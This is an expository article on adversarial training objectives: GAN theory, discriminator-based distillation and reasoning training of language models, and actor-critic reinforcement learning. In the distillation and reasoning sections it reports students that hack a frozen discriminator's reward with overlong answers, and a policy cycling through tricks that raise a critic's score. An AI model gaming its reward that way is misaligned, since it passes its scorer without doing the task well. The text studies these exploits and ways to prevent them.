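Let $p_{\text{data}}(x)$ be the probability of an image $x$ in the real data and $p_g(x)$ its probability under the generator. The value function is then

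$$V=\sum_x\big[p_{\text{data}}(x)\log D(x)+p_g(x)\log(1-D(x))\big]$$

with an integral in place of the sum if $x$ is continuous. While the generator stays fixed, the discriminator can set $D(x)$ separately for each $x$. The derivative of each term is $p_{\text{data}}/D-p_g/(1-D)$, which is zero at

$$D^*(x)=\frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

In an even mix of real and generated images, this is the fraction of the copies of $x$ that are real.

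Suppose there are only two possible images, a cat and a dog. Each makes up half of the real data, but the generator draws the cat 90% of the time. The optimal discriminator outputs 0.5/1.4 ≈ 0.36 for the cat and 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 for the dog. The generator can raise its score by drawing more dogs, which is what the designers want.

Putting $D^*$ back into the value function gives

$$V=-\log4+2\,\text{JSD}(p_{\text{data}}\parallel p_g)$$

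The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) compares two distributions with their average $m=\tfrac12(p_{\text{data}}+p_g)$:

$$\text{JSD}=\tfrac12D_{\text{KL}}(p_{\text{data}}\parallel m)+\tfrac12D_{\text{KL}}(p_g\parallel m)$$

The Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0 if the two distributions are identical and $\log2$ if they have no images in common. In the cat-and-dog example it is 0.10. The generator's best strategy is to reduce it to 0 by matching the distribution of real images exactly. The discriminator then outputs 1/2 for every image, and $V$ is $-\log4$, about −1.39. This is a Nash equilibrium, assuming the generator can produce any distribution and the discriminator can represent any function. Mohebbi Moghadam and colleagues list other pairs of losses that lead the generator to minimise other divergences.

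### Vanishing gradients

The same formula explains why a very good discriminator can be bad for training the generator. Take the Dirac-GAN's real data at 0 and generated point at $\theta$, but let the discriminator be any function. The optimal one outputs 1 at 0 and 0 at $\theta$. The divergence is $\log2$ whether $\theta$ is 5 or 0.1, so moving the generated point closer to 0 doesn't reduce the divergence until the point lands exactly on 0. This follows from the opposed objectives, because the discriminator lowers its own loss by pushing the scores of generated images towards zero, where the original generator loss is nearly flat.

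The discriminator computes the probability $D$ by applying $\sigma(a)=1/(1+e^{-a})$ to its raw output $a$. The derivative of $\log(1-D)$ with respect to $a$ is $-D$, while that of $\log D$ is $1-D$. For an image with $D=0.01$, the slopes have sizes 0.01 and 0.99, so $\log(1-D)$ is nearly flat. Minimising $\log(1-D)$ and maximising $\log D$ both push the score up, but the second pushes 99 times as strongly here, which is why it is called the non-saturating loss.

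The game is then no longer zero-sum. If a generated image's score rises from 0.01 to 0.5, the generator gains 3.91 and the discriminator loses only 0.68.

The non-saturating loss also changes what the generator minimises. Since $\log D^*=\log(p_{\text{data}}/p_g)+\log(1-D^*)$, a generator step against the optimal discriminator follows the gradient of $D_{\text{KL}}(p_g\parallel p_{\text{data}})-2\,\text{JSD}$. The KL term penalises generating images that are rare in the real data very heavily, and leaving out some of the real images much less.

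A steeper loss doesn't help if $a$ hardly changes from one generated image to the next. The Wasserstein GAN addresses this by removing the logarithms from the loss and limiting how steeply the score can vary with the image. In the example with data at 0, the largest achievable gap between the real and generated scores is then proportional to $|\theta|$, so the generator receives a gradient of the same size at $\theta = 0.1$ as at $\theta = 5$.

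### Mode collapse and cycling

For any fixed discriminator, the generator's objective is an average of scores, which it maximises by producing only the highest-scoring output. With scores of 0.36 for the cat and 0.83 for the dog, a fully optimised generator would draw only dogs, which is mode collapse. The optimal discriminator would then assign 1/3 to the dog and 1 to the cat, the generator would switch to drawing only cats, and the cycle would continue, as in matching pennies.

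The opposed objectives cause the generator to switch between outputs, but they don't cause the collapse itself. A fixed scorer would also drive the generator to a single output, and the generator would then stay there. A discriminator lowers the score of whatever the generator overproduces, and this is the only pressure towards variety. If both networks take small steps, the dog's score may fall before the generator has abandoned cats, and the two networks can settle with the generator producing half cats and half dogs. Whether they do depends on the circling dynamics described earlier.

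The discriminator therefore has to learn fast enough that the generator doesn't have time to collapse, but slowly enough that the generator still gets a useful gradient.

### Imitating an expert

In tasks such as driving, nobody has a good formula for the reward, but recordings of skilled drivers are easy to collect. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016, turns such recordings into a reward. The policy acts, and the discriminator learns to distinguish the policy's actions in each situation from the expert's. Reinforcement learning then trains the policy with the discriminator's score as the reward, and the cycle repeats. Only the discriminator receives the demonstrations, which are the training signal from outside the two models.

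The main difference from an image GAN is that an action affects which situations come next. The policy therefore has to maximise its total future score, and it can't get the gradient by differentiating through the discriminator alone, because that total also depends on how the environment responds to its actions.

GAIL belongs to inverse reinforcement learning, which Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, describe as recovering a reward function for which the expert's behaviour is nearly optimal. But the reward that a discriminator recovers depends on the policy as well as on the expert. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, prove this for a language model, the student, that learns to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. If the teacher gives answer $y$ with probability $\tau(y)$ and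 the student with probability $\pi(y)$, the optimal score is

$$r^*(y)=\log\frac{\tau(y)}{\pi(y)}+c$$

where $c$ is the same for all answers to a prompt. The score is high for answers that the teacher gives more often than the student does.

Ma and colleagues give an example with two possible answers, A and B. The teacher gives A 80% of the time, and the student gives it 20%. The optimal score of A exceeds that of B by $\log16$, or 2.77. The table extends their example by following the student as it learns, once with a scorer that is fully retrained at every stage and once with one frozen at the start.

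| Student's share of A | Score of A minus score of B, retrained scorer | Same gap, frozen scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.77 | 2.77 |
| 50% | 1.39 | 2.77 |
| 80% | 0 | 2.77 |
| 90% | −0.81 | 2.77 |

Without a KL penalty, a student trained against the frozen scorer would end up giving A every time. If the scorer is retrained, A loses its reward advantage once the student gives A as often as the teacher does, and B earns more reward if the student gives A more often than that.

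Updating the scorer during training removes an exploit in the same way. Suppose a discriminator gives high scores to extremely long answers because its training data contained none. Once the student starts writing them, they enter the discriminator's training data as student answers. The student's probability $\pi(y)$ is now large and the teacher's probability $\tau(y)$ is tiny, so the score drops without anyone having to notice the exploit. However, this only corrects departures from the teacher, so it doesn't teach the student to avoid mistakes the teacher also makes.

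The table also shows why the final discriminator may be useless on its own. When the student matches the teacher, the score is the same for every answer, so a new model trained against it would learn nothing. When the student nearly matches the teacher, the score mostly reflects the remaining differences between the two, so it may not correct a new model with different faults.

### A moving discriminator against a frozen one

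GANs were hard to apply to text because a generator picks words one at a time, and the discriminator's gradient can't pass through these discrete choices. Shen (2022), in *Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation*, judged that adversarial training had shown promise for generating coherent and varied text but was significantly more complex and unstable than ordinary training. More recent work uses the discriminator's score as a reward for reinforcement learning, as GAIL does.

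Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, apply this to distillation, the training of a small model on a larger one's outputs. Their teacher, GPT-5-Chat, is available only through its text, so the student can't learn from its word probabilities. In their method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), the discriminator starts as a copy of the student with an added layer that outputs one number per answer. It minimises

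$$L=-\log\sigma\big(D(y_{\text{teacher}})-D(y_{\text{student}})\big)$$

The discriminator is trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, which is also used for reward models in RLHF. In RLHF, people choose the winning answer, but here the teacher's answer is always labeled the winner, even if the student's is better. The objectives are opposed because the discriminator is trained to score the student's answers below the teacher's, while the student is trained to raise its own score.

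The student trains with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples several answers to each prompt (eight here) and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. The student maximises $D(y_{\text{student}})$ rather than $L$, so this game isn't exactly zero-sum either.

Chi and colleagues compare this discriminator with a frozen one. To make the frozen version, they fine-tuned a student for one pass through the teacher's answers, trained a discriminator for two passes through that student's outputs, then froze it and used it as the reward. After about 300 steps, the student was hacking the reward, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (words or parts of words), far longer than the teacher's. When the discriminator kept updating, training stayed stable for thousands of steps.

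This is the most direct test of a moving scorer against a frozen one in these language-model studies, and the outcome fits the theory, but it is only one comparison, judged mainly by answer length. Chi and colleagues conclude that GAD shows no sign of reward hacking, but their length measurements leave some doubt. On the main test set, the largest student's answers averaged 439 tokens after GAD, compared with 322 before training and 329 for the teacher. They also chose which saved version of each model to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length.

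To measure quality, GPT-4o rates the student's answer and its own reference answer from 1 to 10. The score is the student's share of the combined ratings, times 100, so 50 means the two answers were rated equally. The baseline is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

| Student | Before training | Fine-tuning | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 |
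| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 |

The teacher scores 51.7. The gains are small, and a judge that favours long answers could account for part of them. But human raters also preferred GAD, which won more than half the time and lost less than 30% of the time in almost all comparisons.

The results also depend on the balance between the networks. Skipping the student's first epoch of fine-tuning lowered the 7-billion model's score from 50.8 to 49.7, which Chi and colleagues attribute to a discriminator that could tell the two models apart too easily. Skipping the discriminator's early training lowered the score to 49.0, slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. Giving the 3-billion student a 7-billion discriminator lowered its score from 48.9 to 47.8.

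A weak gradient can't fully explain this, because GRPO divides the scores by their spread within each group of answers, so their absolute size doesn't matter. More likely, a discriminator can separate student from teacher by a trait all eight answers share, and the remaining differences between the answers then carry little information about which to prefer.

### Replaying old answers

A discriminator that trains only on the student's latest answers can lose what it learned from earlier ones. Ma and colleagues describe a student that stops inventing facts and starts refusing to answer. The discriminator then trains only on refusals from the student, which may later return to inventing facts without a penalty, as in the cat-and-dog cycle.

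To fix this, they replace half of each discriminator batch with stored comparisons between teacher and student answers from recent steps. The student still trains only on fresh answers. In the two-answer example, suppose A and B are equally common in the store. When the student gives A 20% of the time, adding the stored comparisons reduces the gap between the scores from 2.77 to 2.01, so the discriminator reacts less to short-term changes in the student's answers.

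The stored answers also shift the point where the student settles. If the store never changed, the gap would still be 0.77 when the student matched the teacher and would stay positive all the way to 100% A, so the student would overshoot, much as it does with a frozen scorer. Ma and colleagues limit this bias by keeping only the latest 4,096 comparisons, about 16 steps' worth, so the store comes to resemble the student's current answers as the student settles. Their proof of an improvement assumes that the bias is smaller than the reduction in noise.

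Replay beat GAD in all 24 combinations of two students (one Qwen, one Llama), three judge models and four sets of prompts. The average gain was between 1.0 and 2.0 points, depending on the student and judge. Ma and colleagues point out that the 24 results are not independent, since they share prompts and references.

They also tracked how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above the student's. In one training run, this rate fell below 50% six times with GAD but only once with replay. Each dip means that the student was temporarily fooling the discriminator more often than not.

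### Training models to reason

Cai and colleagues use expert answers to train a model to reason before it answers. Their method, relativistic adversarial reasoning optimisation (RARO), pairs a policy with a critic, a discriminator that sees an expert's answer and the policy's answer to the same question and has to pick the expert's. One language model plays both roles, but as critic it earns a reward only for correct verdicts, so it gains nothing by judging its own answers leniently.

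In an earlier version, the critic saw one answer at a time. As the policy approached the expert's level, the critic could only guess, so the policy's rewards became random. RARO therefore lets the critic declare a tie. In separate tuning runs, Cai and colleagues got the best results when a tie gave the critic a reward of 0.55 and the policy 0.6. Since a correct choice gives the critic a reward of 1, it should declare a tie whenever its chance of being right is below 55%. Near the expert's level, the policy then gets a steady reward of 0.6 instead of a random one.

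Ties also make the game slightly cooperative, because the two rewards add up to 1.15 when the critic declares a tie and only 1 when it picks an answer.

The table compares RARO with the best of four other methods that learn without a verifier, and with reinforcement learning that uses a real verifier. In Countdown, the model must combine four whole numbers to make 24. DeepMath is a collection of general mathematics problems. The poetry result is how often GPT-5 judged the model's poem better than the expert's.

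| Task and model size | RARO | Best alternative without a verifier | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion | 54.4% | 40.7% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 57.5% | 49.3% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 25.0% | 5.9% | Not available |

The two mathematical tasks are the stronger evidence, because an exact checker measures true quality there and plays no part in RARO's training. Cai and colleagues removed the replay buffer, which holds all earlier expert and policy answers and supplies half of the critic's examples, but they did not test a frozen critic. Without the buffer, the 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about what plain fine-tuning achieves. They observed the policy cycling through a fixed set of tricks that raised the critic's score. Updating the scorer is therefore not enough to stop an exploit permanently if the scorer's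 training data no longer include examples of it.

Training was stable on Countdown and DeepMath. On poetry, the policy's and critic's rewards both oscillated, though the poems improved overall.

RARO also shows that a discriminator can remain useful if training stops before equilibrium. Cai and colleagues had the 1.5-billion-parameter model write 16 answers to each DeepMath problem, then used the trained critic to pick one in a knockout tournament. The winning answers were correct 53.6% of the time, compared with 41.3% for single answers in the main results.

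*Generative Adversarial Reasoner* (Liu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) combines opposed and accuracy objectives. It divides a model's reasoning into slices of up to about 320 tokens, and a discriminator judges whether each slice is sound. The reasoner's reward is the fraction of slices that pass, plus 1 if the final answer is correct. The discriminator gets one reward for telling the reasoner's slices from reference slices, and another, with half the weight, when its judgments agree with the correctness of the final answer. The first reward pushes the discriminator to give the reasoner's slices low scores, while the second pushes it to give them high scores when the final answer is correct.

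On the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improved from 54.0% to 61.3% after training, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model improved from 43.7% to 53.7%. The training also rewarded correct answers directly, so these gains don't isolate the effect of the discriminator.

### Playing against an earlier self

Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN), a method from 2024, needs no separate discriminator. In each round, the model from the previous round, $\pi_t$, writes answers to prompts for which human answers exist. The new model $\pi_\theta$ then trains to separate the human answers from these, using as its score

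$$r(y)=\lambda\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y)}{\pi_t(y)}$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant. To score human answers higher, the model must make them more probable than its predecessor did, so learning to discriminate and learning to generate become the same update. Once $\pi_t$ reproduces the human answers, there is nothing left to separate and training stops, as in a GAN.

One of the baselines in Cai and colleagues' experiments closely resembles SPIN. It uses three rounds of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers without a reward model. In each pair, the expert's answer is treated as better than the model's own. On DeepMath, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 36.9% after its best round, down from 44.2% before any training.

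For ordinary chat, a single round of collecting the student's answers may be enough. *SODA* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects one answer per prompt from the student before training and pairs it with GPT-5-Chat's answer. After brief fine-tuning, the student is trained with DPO on these fixed pairs. SODA matched or beat GAD in 15 of 16 combinations of model and test set, by 0.9 points on average, and training a 7-billion-parameter model took about 4 hours instead of 40. Chen and colleagues took the GAD scores from Chi and colleagues' paper instead of rerunning GAD, so small differences may come from the evaluation. Ma and colleagues did not include SODA among their baselines.

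SODA's success is consistent with the failure of the frozen discriminator. That discriminator scored any new answer the student generated, so the student could search for answers that the discriminator overrated. In SODA, the student learns only from a fixed list of answers, with no separate scorer to exploit.

The method seems to work better when the rejected answers come from the student itself. When Chen and colleagues used another model's answers instead, the score of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen student fell from 49.2 to 48.0. Replacing the rejected answers with new ones from the partly trained student also lowered the score, to 48.5 after 100 steps and 47.8 after 200. Chen and colleagues explain that the student's newer answers are closer to the teacher's in quality, so there is less to learn from the contrast. For the same reason, they expect the method to work less well for students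 of 72 billion parameters or more, whose first answers may already rival the teacher's.

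## Accuracy objectives: actor-critic reinforcement learning

In actor-critic reinforcement learning, the critic, unlike a discriminator, learns from the rewards that follow the actor's actions. If the actor improves, the values the critic is trained to predict also rise.

The actor is a policy $\pi_\theta$ that picks an action $a$ in each situation, or state, $s$. For a walking robot, the state might be its joint angles and speeds, the action the force at each joint, and the reward the distance it covers in that instant. The actor should maximise the return, which is the sum of all later rewards, with a reward $t$ steps ahead multiplied by $\gamma^t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is usually just below 1. We write $Q^\pi(s,a)$ for the average return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following the policy. The critic $Q_\phi(s,a)$ is a model that predicts it:

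$$J(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}\left[Q_\phi(s,\pi_\theta(s))\right],\qquad L(\theta,\phi)=\mathbb{E}\left[(Q_\phi(s,a)-Q^\pi(s,a))^2\right]$$

Because $Q^\pi$ is unknown, most critics use temporal-difference learning, which replaces it with a target equal to the reward just received plus the critic's discounted prediction for the next step, $r+\gamma Q_\phi(s',a')$. For example, if the critic predicts a return of 20, the robot receives a reward of 1, and the critic then predicts 22 from the new state, the target with $\gamma=0.99$ is 22.78, so the critic raises its prediction of 20. The actor shifts its action in the direction that increases $Q_\phi$ and, in this form of the method, never uses the reward directly.

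*Stackelberg Actor-Critic* (Zheng, Fiez and colleagues, 2021) treats actor-critic learning as a general-sum game. A change in the critic's parameters $\phi$ that raises every prediction always raises the actor's objective $J$, but it can raise or lower the critic's loss $L$, so $L$ is neither $-J$ nor $J$.

### A one-step example

Zheng and colleagues illustrate the dynamics with a task that ends after one action. The action is a number $\theta$ between −1 and 1, the reward is $-\tfrac15\theta^2$, and the best action is therefore 0. The critic can only represent straight lines through the origin, $Q_\phi(\theta)=\phi\theta$, which gives

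$$J=\phi\theta,\qquad L=\left(\phi\theta+\tfrac15\theta^2\right)^2$$

At $\theta=1$, the critic predicts the reward exactly if $\phi=-0.2$. This negative slope pushes the actor towards the best action, 0. But the critic's gradient, $2\theta^2(\phi+\theta/5)$, vanishes as $\theta$ approaches 0, because every line through the origin predicts the reward of action 0 correctly. The slope is still negative when the actor reaches 0, so the actor overshoots. The critic learns a positive slope only after the actor has passed 0, and this slope brings the actor back.

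We can't tell from the Jacobian whether this circling stops, since both its eigenvalues are zero at the resting point. But if the steps are infinitely small and the learning rates are equal, the quantity $\tfrac12\phi^2+\tfrac1{10}\theta^4$ falls at the rate $2\theta^2\phi^2$, so the swings die out, though ever more slowly. Zheng and colleagues' simulation also cycles a great deal before it converges.

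The example also shows a weakness of accuracy objectives. The loss measures only the critic's prediction, but the actor learns from the prediction's slope. At $\theta=1$ and $\phi=-0.2$ the critic's loss is zero, even though its slope is −0.2 and the slope of the true reward is −0.4.

### When an accurate critic becomes an opponent

Pfau and Vinyals write GANs and actor-critic methods in one bilevel form, with $F$ as the scorer's loss and $f$ as the generator's:

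$$\phi^*=\arg\min_\phi F(\phi,\theta^*(\phi)),\qquad \theta^*(\phi)=\arg\min_\theta f(\phi,\theta)$$

$F$ is the discriminator's classification loss in a GAN and the critic's prediction error in an actor-critic method. Because $F$ and $f$ can be any functions, this form alone doesn't determine whether the objectives conflict. The conflict comes from the environment that Pfau and Vinyals imagine for the GAN, where a coin flip between a real picture and the actor's picture decides the reward.

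An actor-critic method needs a few changes before it matches a GAN exactly in this environment. The actor must not have access to the real picture, or it could copy it. The critic must use the classification loss instead of squared error, which also rescales the actor's gradient. The actor must also skip its update whenever the environment shows a real picture.

For the generator that draws cats 90% of the time when only half the real pictures are cats, the best possible predictions of the reward are 0.36 for a cat and 0.83 for a dog. These predictions are correct, but if the generator switches to dogs, the average reward stays at 0.5, because the coin flip still decides it. Dogs are associated with high rewards only because the generator rarely draws them. The critic has learned a correlation, and the actor uses it as if it were a cause. Once the generator draws more dogs, the correlation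 weakens and the critic lowers its score for dogs.

How strongly an accurate critic opposes the actor depends on the task. An actor can raise its score by increasing the true return or by choosing actions that the critic overrates, and further training of the critic removes only the gains from overrating. In Pfau and Vinyals' environment, the actor cannot increase the true return, so the critic eventually cancels every gain. When a robot learns to walk, many gains come from a higher true return, so they remain. Near the best policy that the actor can reach, small changes to the policy barely affect the true return, and most of the remaining gains in score come from the critic's errors. We should therefore expect more conflict late in training than at the start.

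This reasoning assumes that the critic keeps receiving data about the actor's new actions. Without such data, the critic doesn't correct its errors, and the actor exploits them. Pfau and Vinyals support their argument with a construction, not an experiment, so the argument explains how opposition can arise but doesn't measure how often it does in ordinary reinforcement learning.

Opposition is also useful in a GAN. A critic that correctly reflected the generator's lack of influence would give the generator a gradient of zero, so it would learn nothing. Pfau and Vinyals therefore say they would generally prefer their GANs to be adversarial.

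Engineers can also use a separate scorer for each role. In *ACtuAL* (2017), a discriminator rewards a text generator, and a critic predicts that reward after each word. The discriminator's objective opposes the generator's, while the critic only has to predict accurately. On a standard set of English news text, the method lowered the average negative log-likelihood of test sequences from 152.9 to 149.4. The best results also included some ordinary training on the real text, so the gain does not come from the adversarial reward alone.

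### Baselines and maximised critics

Some actor-critic methods use the critic only as a baseline. The actor samples an action, observes the actual return $R$, subtracts the critic's prediction $b(s)$ for that state, and makes the action more likely in proportion to the difference:

$$\theta\leftarrow\theta+\eta\,(R-b(s))\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)$$

Suppose action A always returns 10, action B always returns 8, and the policy picks each half the time. Let $\theta$ be the log-odds of A, so $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$ is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B.

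| Baseline | Update after A | Update after B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 5 | −4 | 0.5 |
| 100 | −45 | 46 | 0.5 |

Updates are in units of $\eta$. An accurate baseline removes the noise and a very inaccurate one adds a lot, but the average update favours A by the same amount whichever baseline is used. This is because the probabilities of all actions sum to 1, so any term that doesn't depend on the action, such as the baseline, cancels on average. The actor therefore doesn't benefit from the baseline's errors, although enough noise can still ruin training in practice.

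If the actor instead maximises the critic's output, the critic's errors can lead it to choose worse actions. For example, if A is better than B but the critic rates A at 10 and B at 11, the actor chooses B. Pfau and Vinyals warn that a policy optimised against a wrong value function may fail to explore, so the critic never receives the data that would correct it.

Some errors in such a critic are harmless. Konda and Tsitsiklis, in *On Actor-Critic Algorithms*, show that the true gradient depends on $Q^\pi$ only through its average product with $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$. The critic's errors therefore don't bias the actor if they are uncorrelated with each component of that vector under the current policy, as when the error is the same for every action in a state. This means the critic needs to learn only as many features of the return as the actor has parameters.

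Wen, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient*, derive how far the actor's score is from the truth. Let $\delta$ be the gap between the temporal-difference target and the critic's prediction:

$$(1-\gamma)\left(\text{true return}-\text{predicted return}\right)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\delta(s,a)\right]$$

The average on the right is over the states and actions that the current policy visits, with later ones discounted. Many critics, however, train on a replay buffer of experience from earlier policies. Such a critic can have a low loss on the buffer but large errors on states and actions that the policy has only recently started to visit. Wen and colleagues estimate the gap and add a correction to the actor's update, which improved learning speed and final performance in some of their tests.

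### Overestimation and twin critics

Even if a critic's errors average zero, an actor that maximises the critic's predictions will favour actions the critic overestimates. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and each prediction is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal odds. The higher prediction is +1 three times out of four, so it averages 0.5. Temporal-difference learning then includes this excess in the target for the previous state, where the actor's choice adds a further excess. With $\gamma=0.99$, an excess of 0.5 at every step would build up to 50.

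The actor in that example compares all actions and takes the best. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that small gradient steps have the same effect. The actor steps in the direction that raises the critic's predicted return fastest. An equally long step in the direction that raises the true return fastest would raise the prediction no more, and the true return at least as much. So if the critic doesn't, on average, underrate the policy that this second step would reach, it must overrate the policy that the actor reaches.

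They also tested whether the actor makes these errors grow. Their critics use a target network, a slowly updated copy of the critic that supplies the next-step prediction. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the critic's predictions converged at every update speed when the policy was fixed. When the policy was trained on those predictions, updating the copy quickly made them diverge.

Fujimoto and colleagues' algorithm, TD3, trains two critics and uses the smaller of their predictions in the target for both:

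$$y=r+\gamma\min\left(Q_{\phi_1}(s',a'),\,Q_{\phi_2}(s',a')\right)$$

TD3 also updates the actor once for every two critic updates. It adds a little noise to the next action $a'$ so that a narrow peak in the critic's predictions has less influence. The table shows the average return at the end of training when Fujimoto and colleagues removed one component at a time.

| Simulated robot | Full TD3 | One critic's prediction instead of the minimum | No actor delay | No noise on $a'$ |
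|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 9,533 | 9,793 | 9,591 | 8,988 |
| Hopper | 3,305 | 1,837 | 2,407 | 2,393 |
| Walker2d | 4,565 | 2,579 | 4,696 | 4,034 |
| Ant | 4,185 | 850 | 3,754 | 4,155 |

Taking the minimum matters most on three of the four robots, and removing it lowers the return on Ant by 80%. It makes no useful difference on HalfCheetah, where adding it without the other two components lowered the return from 8,401 to 6,470. The same addition raised the return on Ant from 564 to 3,819.

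The minimum can also be too low. If the two critics in the two-action example made independent errors, the smaller prediction for the chosen action would average −0.25. Fujimoto and colleagues prefer this error to overestimation because the actor avoids actions with underestimated values, so low predictions tend not to spread through training. But the actor may then miss good actions, and *Estimation Error Correction in Deep Reinforcement Learning for Deterministic Actor-Critic Methods* (2021) treats the remaining underestimation as a separate problem. Researchers still build on TD3, as in part of the 2025 thesis *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*.

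### Convergence with a faster critic

If the policy stands still, the critic faces an ordinary prediction problem. Konda and Tsitsiklis make use of this by letting the actor's step size $\beta_k$ shrink faster than the critic's step size $c_k$, so that

$$\sum_k\left(\frac{\beta_k}{c_k}\right)^d<\infty$$

for some positive $d$, on top of the usual conditions for noisy gradient methods. For example, $c_k=k^{-0.6}$ and $\beta_k=k^{-1}$ are allowed, and by step 10,000 the critic's steps are 40 times as large as the actor's. To the critic the policy then looks almost fixed, and to the actor the critic looks almost fully trained.

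They prove that, with probability 1, the gradient of the true objective repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to zero if the critic learns from complete stretches of experience. If the critic relies partly on its own next predictions, they prove only that the gradient comes within a small distance of zero. The theorem requires a critic that is linear in its features, features rich enough to cover $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and smaller actor steps when the critic's parameters are large. They don't prove that the policy stops changing or that it is the best one.

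The actor can also learn faster than the critic, as Bhatnagar, Borkar and Guin (2022) show in *Actor-Critic or Critic-Actor?*. Training then resembles value iteration, in which the policy always takes the best action under the current value estimates while those estimates slowly improve. The usual order, with a faster critic, resembles policy iteration, which repeatedly works out a policy's value and then improves the policy. They prove that the reversed method gets as close as desired to the optimal values if the actor and critic are both tables with a separate entry for every state. In their experiments, it was about as accurate as the usual order.

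Zheng and colleagues keep the critic as the follower but change the actor's update to include the critic's response. An ordinary actor treats $\phi$ as fixed. Theirs follows the total derivative

$$\nabla_\theta J-\left(\nabla_{\phi\theta}L\right)^\top\left(\nabla^2_{\phi\phi}L\right)^{-1}\nabla_\phi J$$

where the added term estimates how the best critic shifts when the policy moves, and how that shift changes the score. In the one-step example, the best critic for action $\theta$ is $\phi=-\theta/5$, so the score after the critic responds is $-\tfrac15\theta^2$, which is the true reward. At $\theta=1$ the corrected slope is −0.4, as it should be, instead of −0.2. The circling disappears too.

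The formula works less well for large networks. It assumes that the critic is already close to its best response. The matrix inverse can also be unstable, so Zheng and colleagues add a constant to the matrix's diagonal. The larger this constant, the closer the method is to ordinary actor-critic. Their theorem guarantees convergence only if training starts near a stable equilibrium and the critic learns faster than the actor.

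In Zheng and colleagues' tests on simulated robots and a pole-balancing task, leading actors did at least as well as ordinary ones and often better. On pole balancing, a leading actor with one critic step per actor step beat an ordinary actor with 80 critic steps per actor step. Making the critic the leader worked less well and, on Walker2d, did worse than the standard algorithm it modified. They attribute this to the critic's squared error usually having a well-defined minimum, which makes the critic's best response easier to estimate than the actor's.

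The gains were smaller for soft actor-critic, a method that rewards the actor for keeping its actions varied. This bonus adds curvature to the actor's objective, and that curvature already damps the circling.

### Pessimistic critics for fixed data

In offline reinforcement learning, the actor learns from a fixed log of past experience. This is useful in settings such as healthcare, where trying out a half-trained policy would be dangerous. But if the critic overrates an action that is missing from the log, no new data will correct the error.

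Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, deal with this by training the critic against the actor. Their method, ATAC, compares the actor's actions with those in the log, which came from some earlier behaviour policy:

$$J=\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\left[Q_\phi(s,\pi_\theta(s))-Q_\phi(s,a)\right],\qquad L=J+\beta E$$

Here $E$ is the critic's mean squared prediction error on the log, and $\beta$ now sets the weight of accuracy. At $\beta=0$ we have $L=J$, and the objectives are exactly opposed. With a positive $\beta$, the critic learns the predictions least favorable to the actor that still roughly fit the recorded rewards.

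A made-up example shows what each term does. The log contains one state, in which the behaviour policy chose A half the time, for a reward of 4, and B the other half, for a reward of 6. It never chose C. Predictions must lie between 0 and 10. A critic with only an accuracy objective could give C any value. If it gave C a 9, the actor would pick C. By rating C at 0, ATAC's critic can lower the actor's score without becoming less accurate on the log, so the actor avoids C. The table gives the best policy against such a critic.

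| $\beta$ | How often the actor picks B instead of A | Actor's score $J$ | True gain over the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.5 | 1 |
| 10 | 100% | 0.95 | 1 |

At $\beta=0$ the critic can ignore the rewards and penalise any departure from the log, so the actor copies the behaviour policy. Cheng and colleagues note that, with a suitably rich set of critics, this case resembles a Wasserstein GAN. At high $\beta$ the critic's predictions for A and B are nearly accurate, and its opposition to the actor mainly affects C.

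Cheng and colleagues prove in general that the actor's score never exceeds its true gain, up to a constant factor of $1-\gamma$. The critic can always choose the true value function of the actor's policy, which has zero error. Since the critic minimises $J+\beta E$, the score it gives can't be higher than the score under the true values, which measures the actual improvement. The actor can always score 0 by copying the behaviour policy, so the policy with the highest score has a true gain of at least 0. This holds for any $\beta\geq0$, whereas earlier pessimistic methods guaranteed an improvement only for well-chosen settings.

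The proof assumes that the critic can represent the true values and that the actor can represent the behaviour policy. A finite log of $N$ steps adds a statistical error that includes a term proportional to $\beta/N$, so the guarantee can fail if $\beta$ is very large. Under a further assumption about the critic, and with $\beta$ growing as $N^{2/3}$, ATAC also performs nearly as well as any policy whose states and actions the log covers well. These finite-data results apply to a random mixture of all the policies from training, not to the final policy.

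The practical version gives the critic a learning rate 1,000 times the actor's. It uses two critics, as TD3 does, but the actor maximises the output of only one. When Cheng and colleagues had the actor maximise the smaller of the two outputs, its loss oscillated between the critics at low $\beta$. Using the smaller output, which is meant to reduce overestimation, can therefore cause oscillation when the critics are also trained against the actor.

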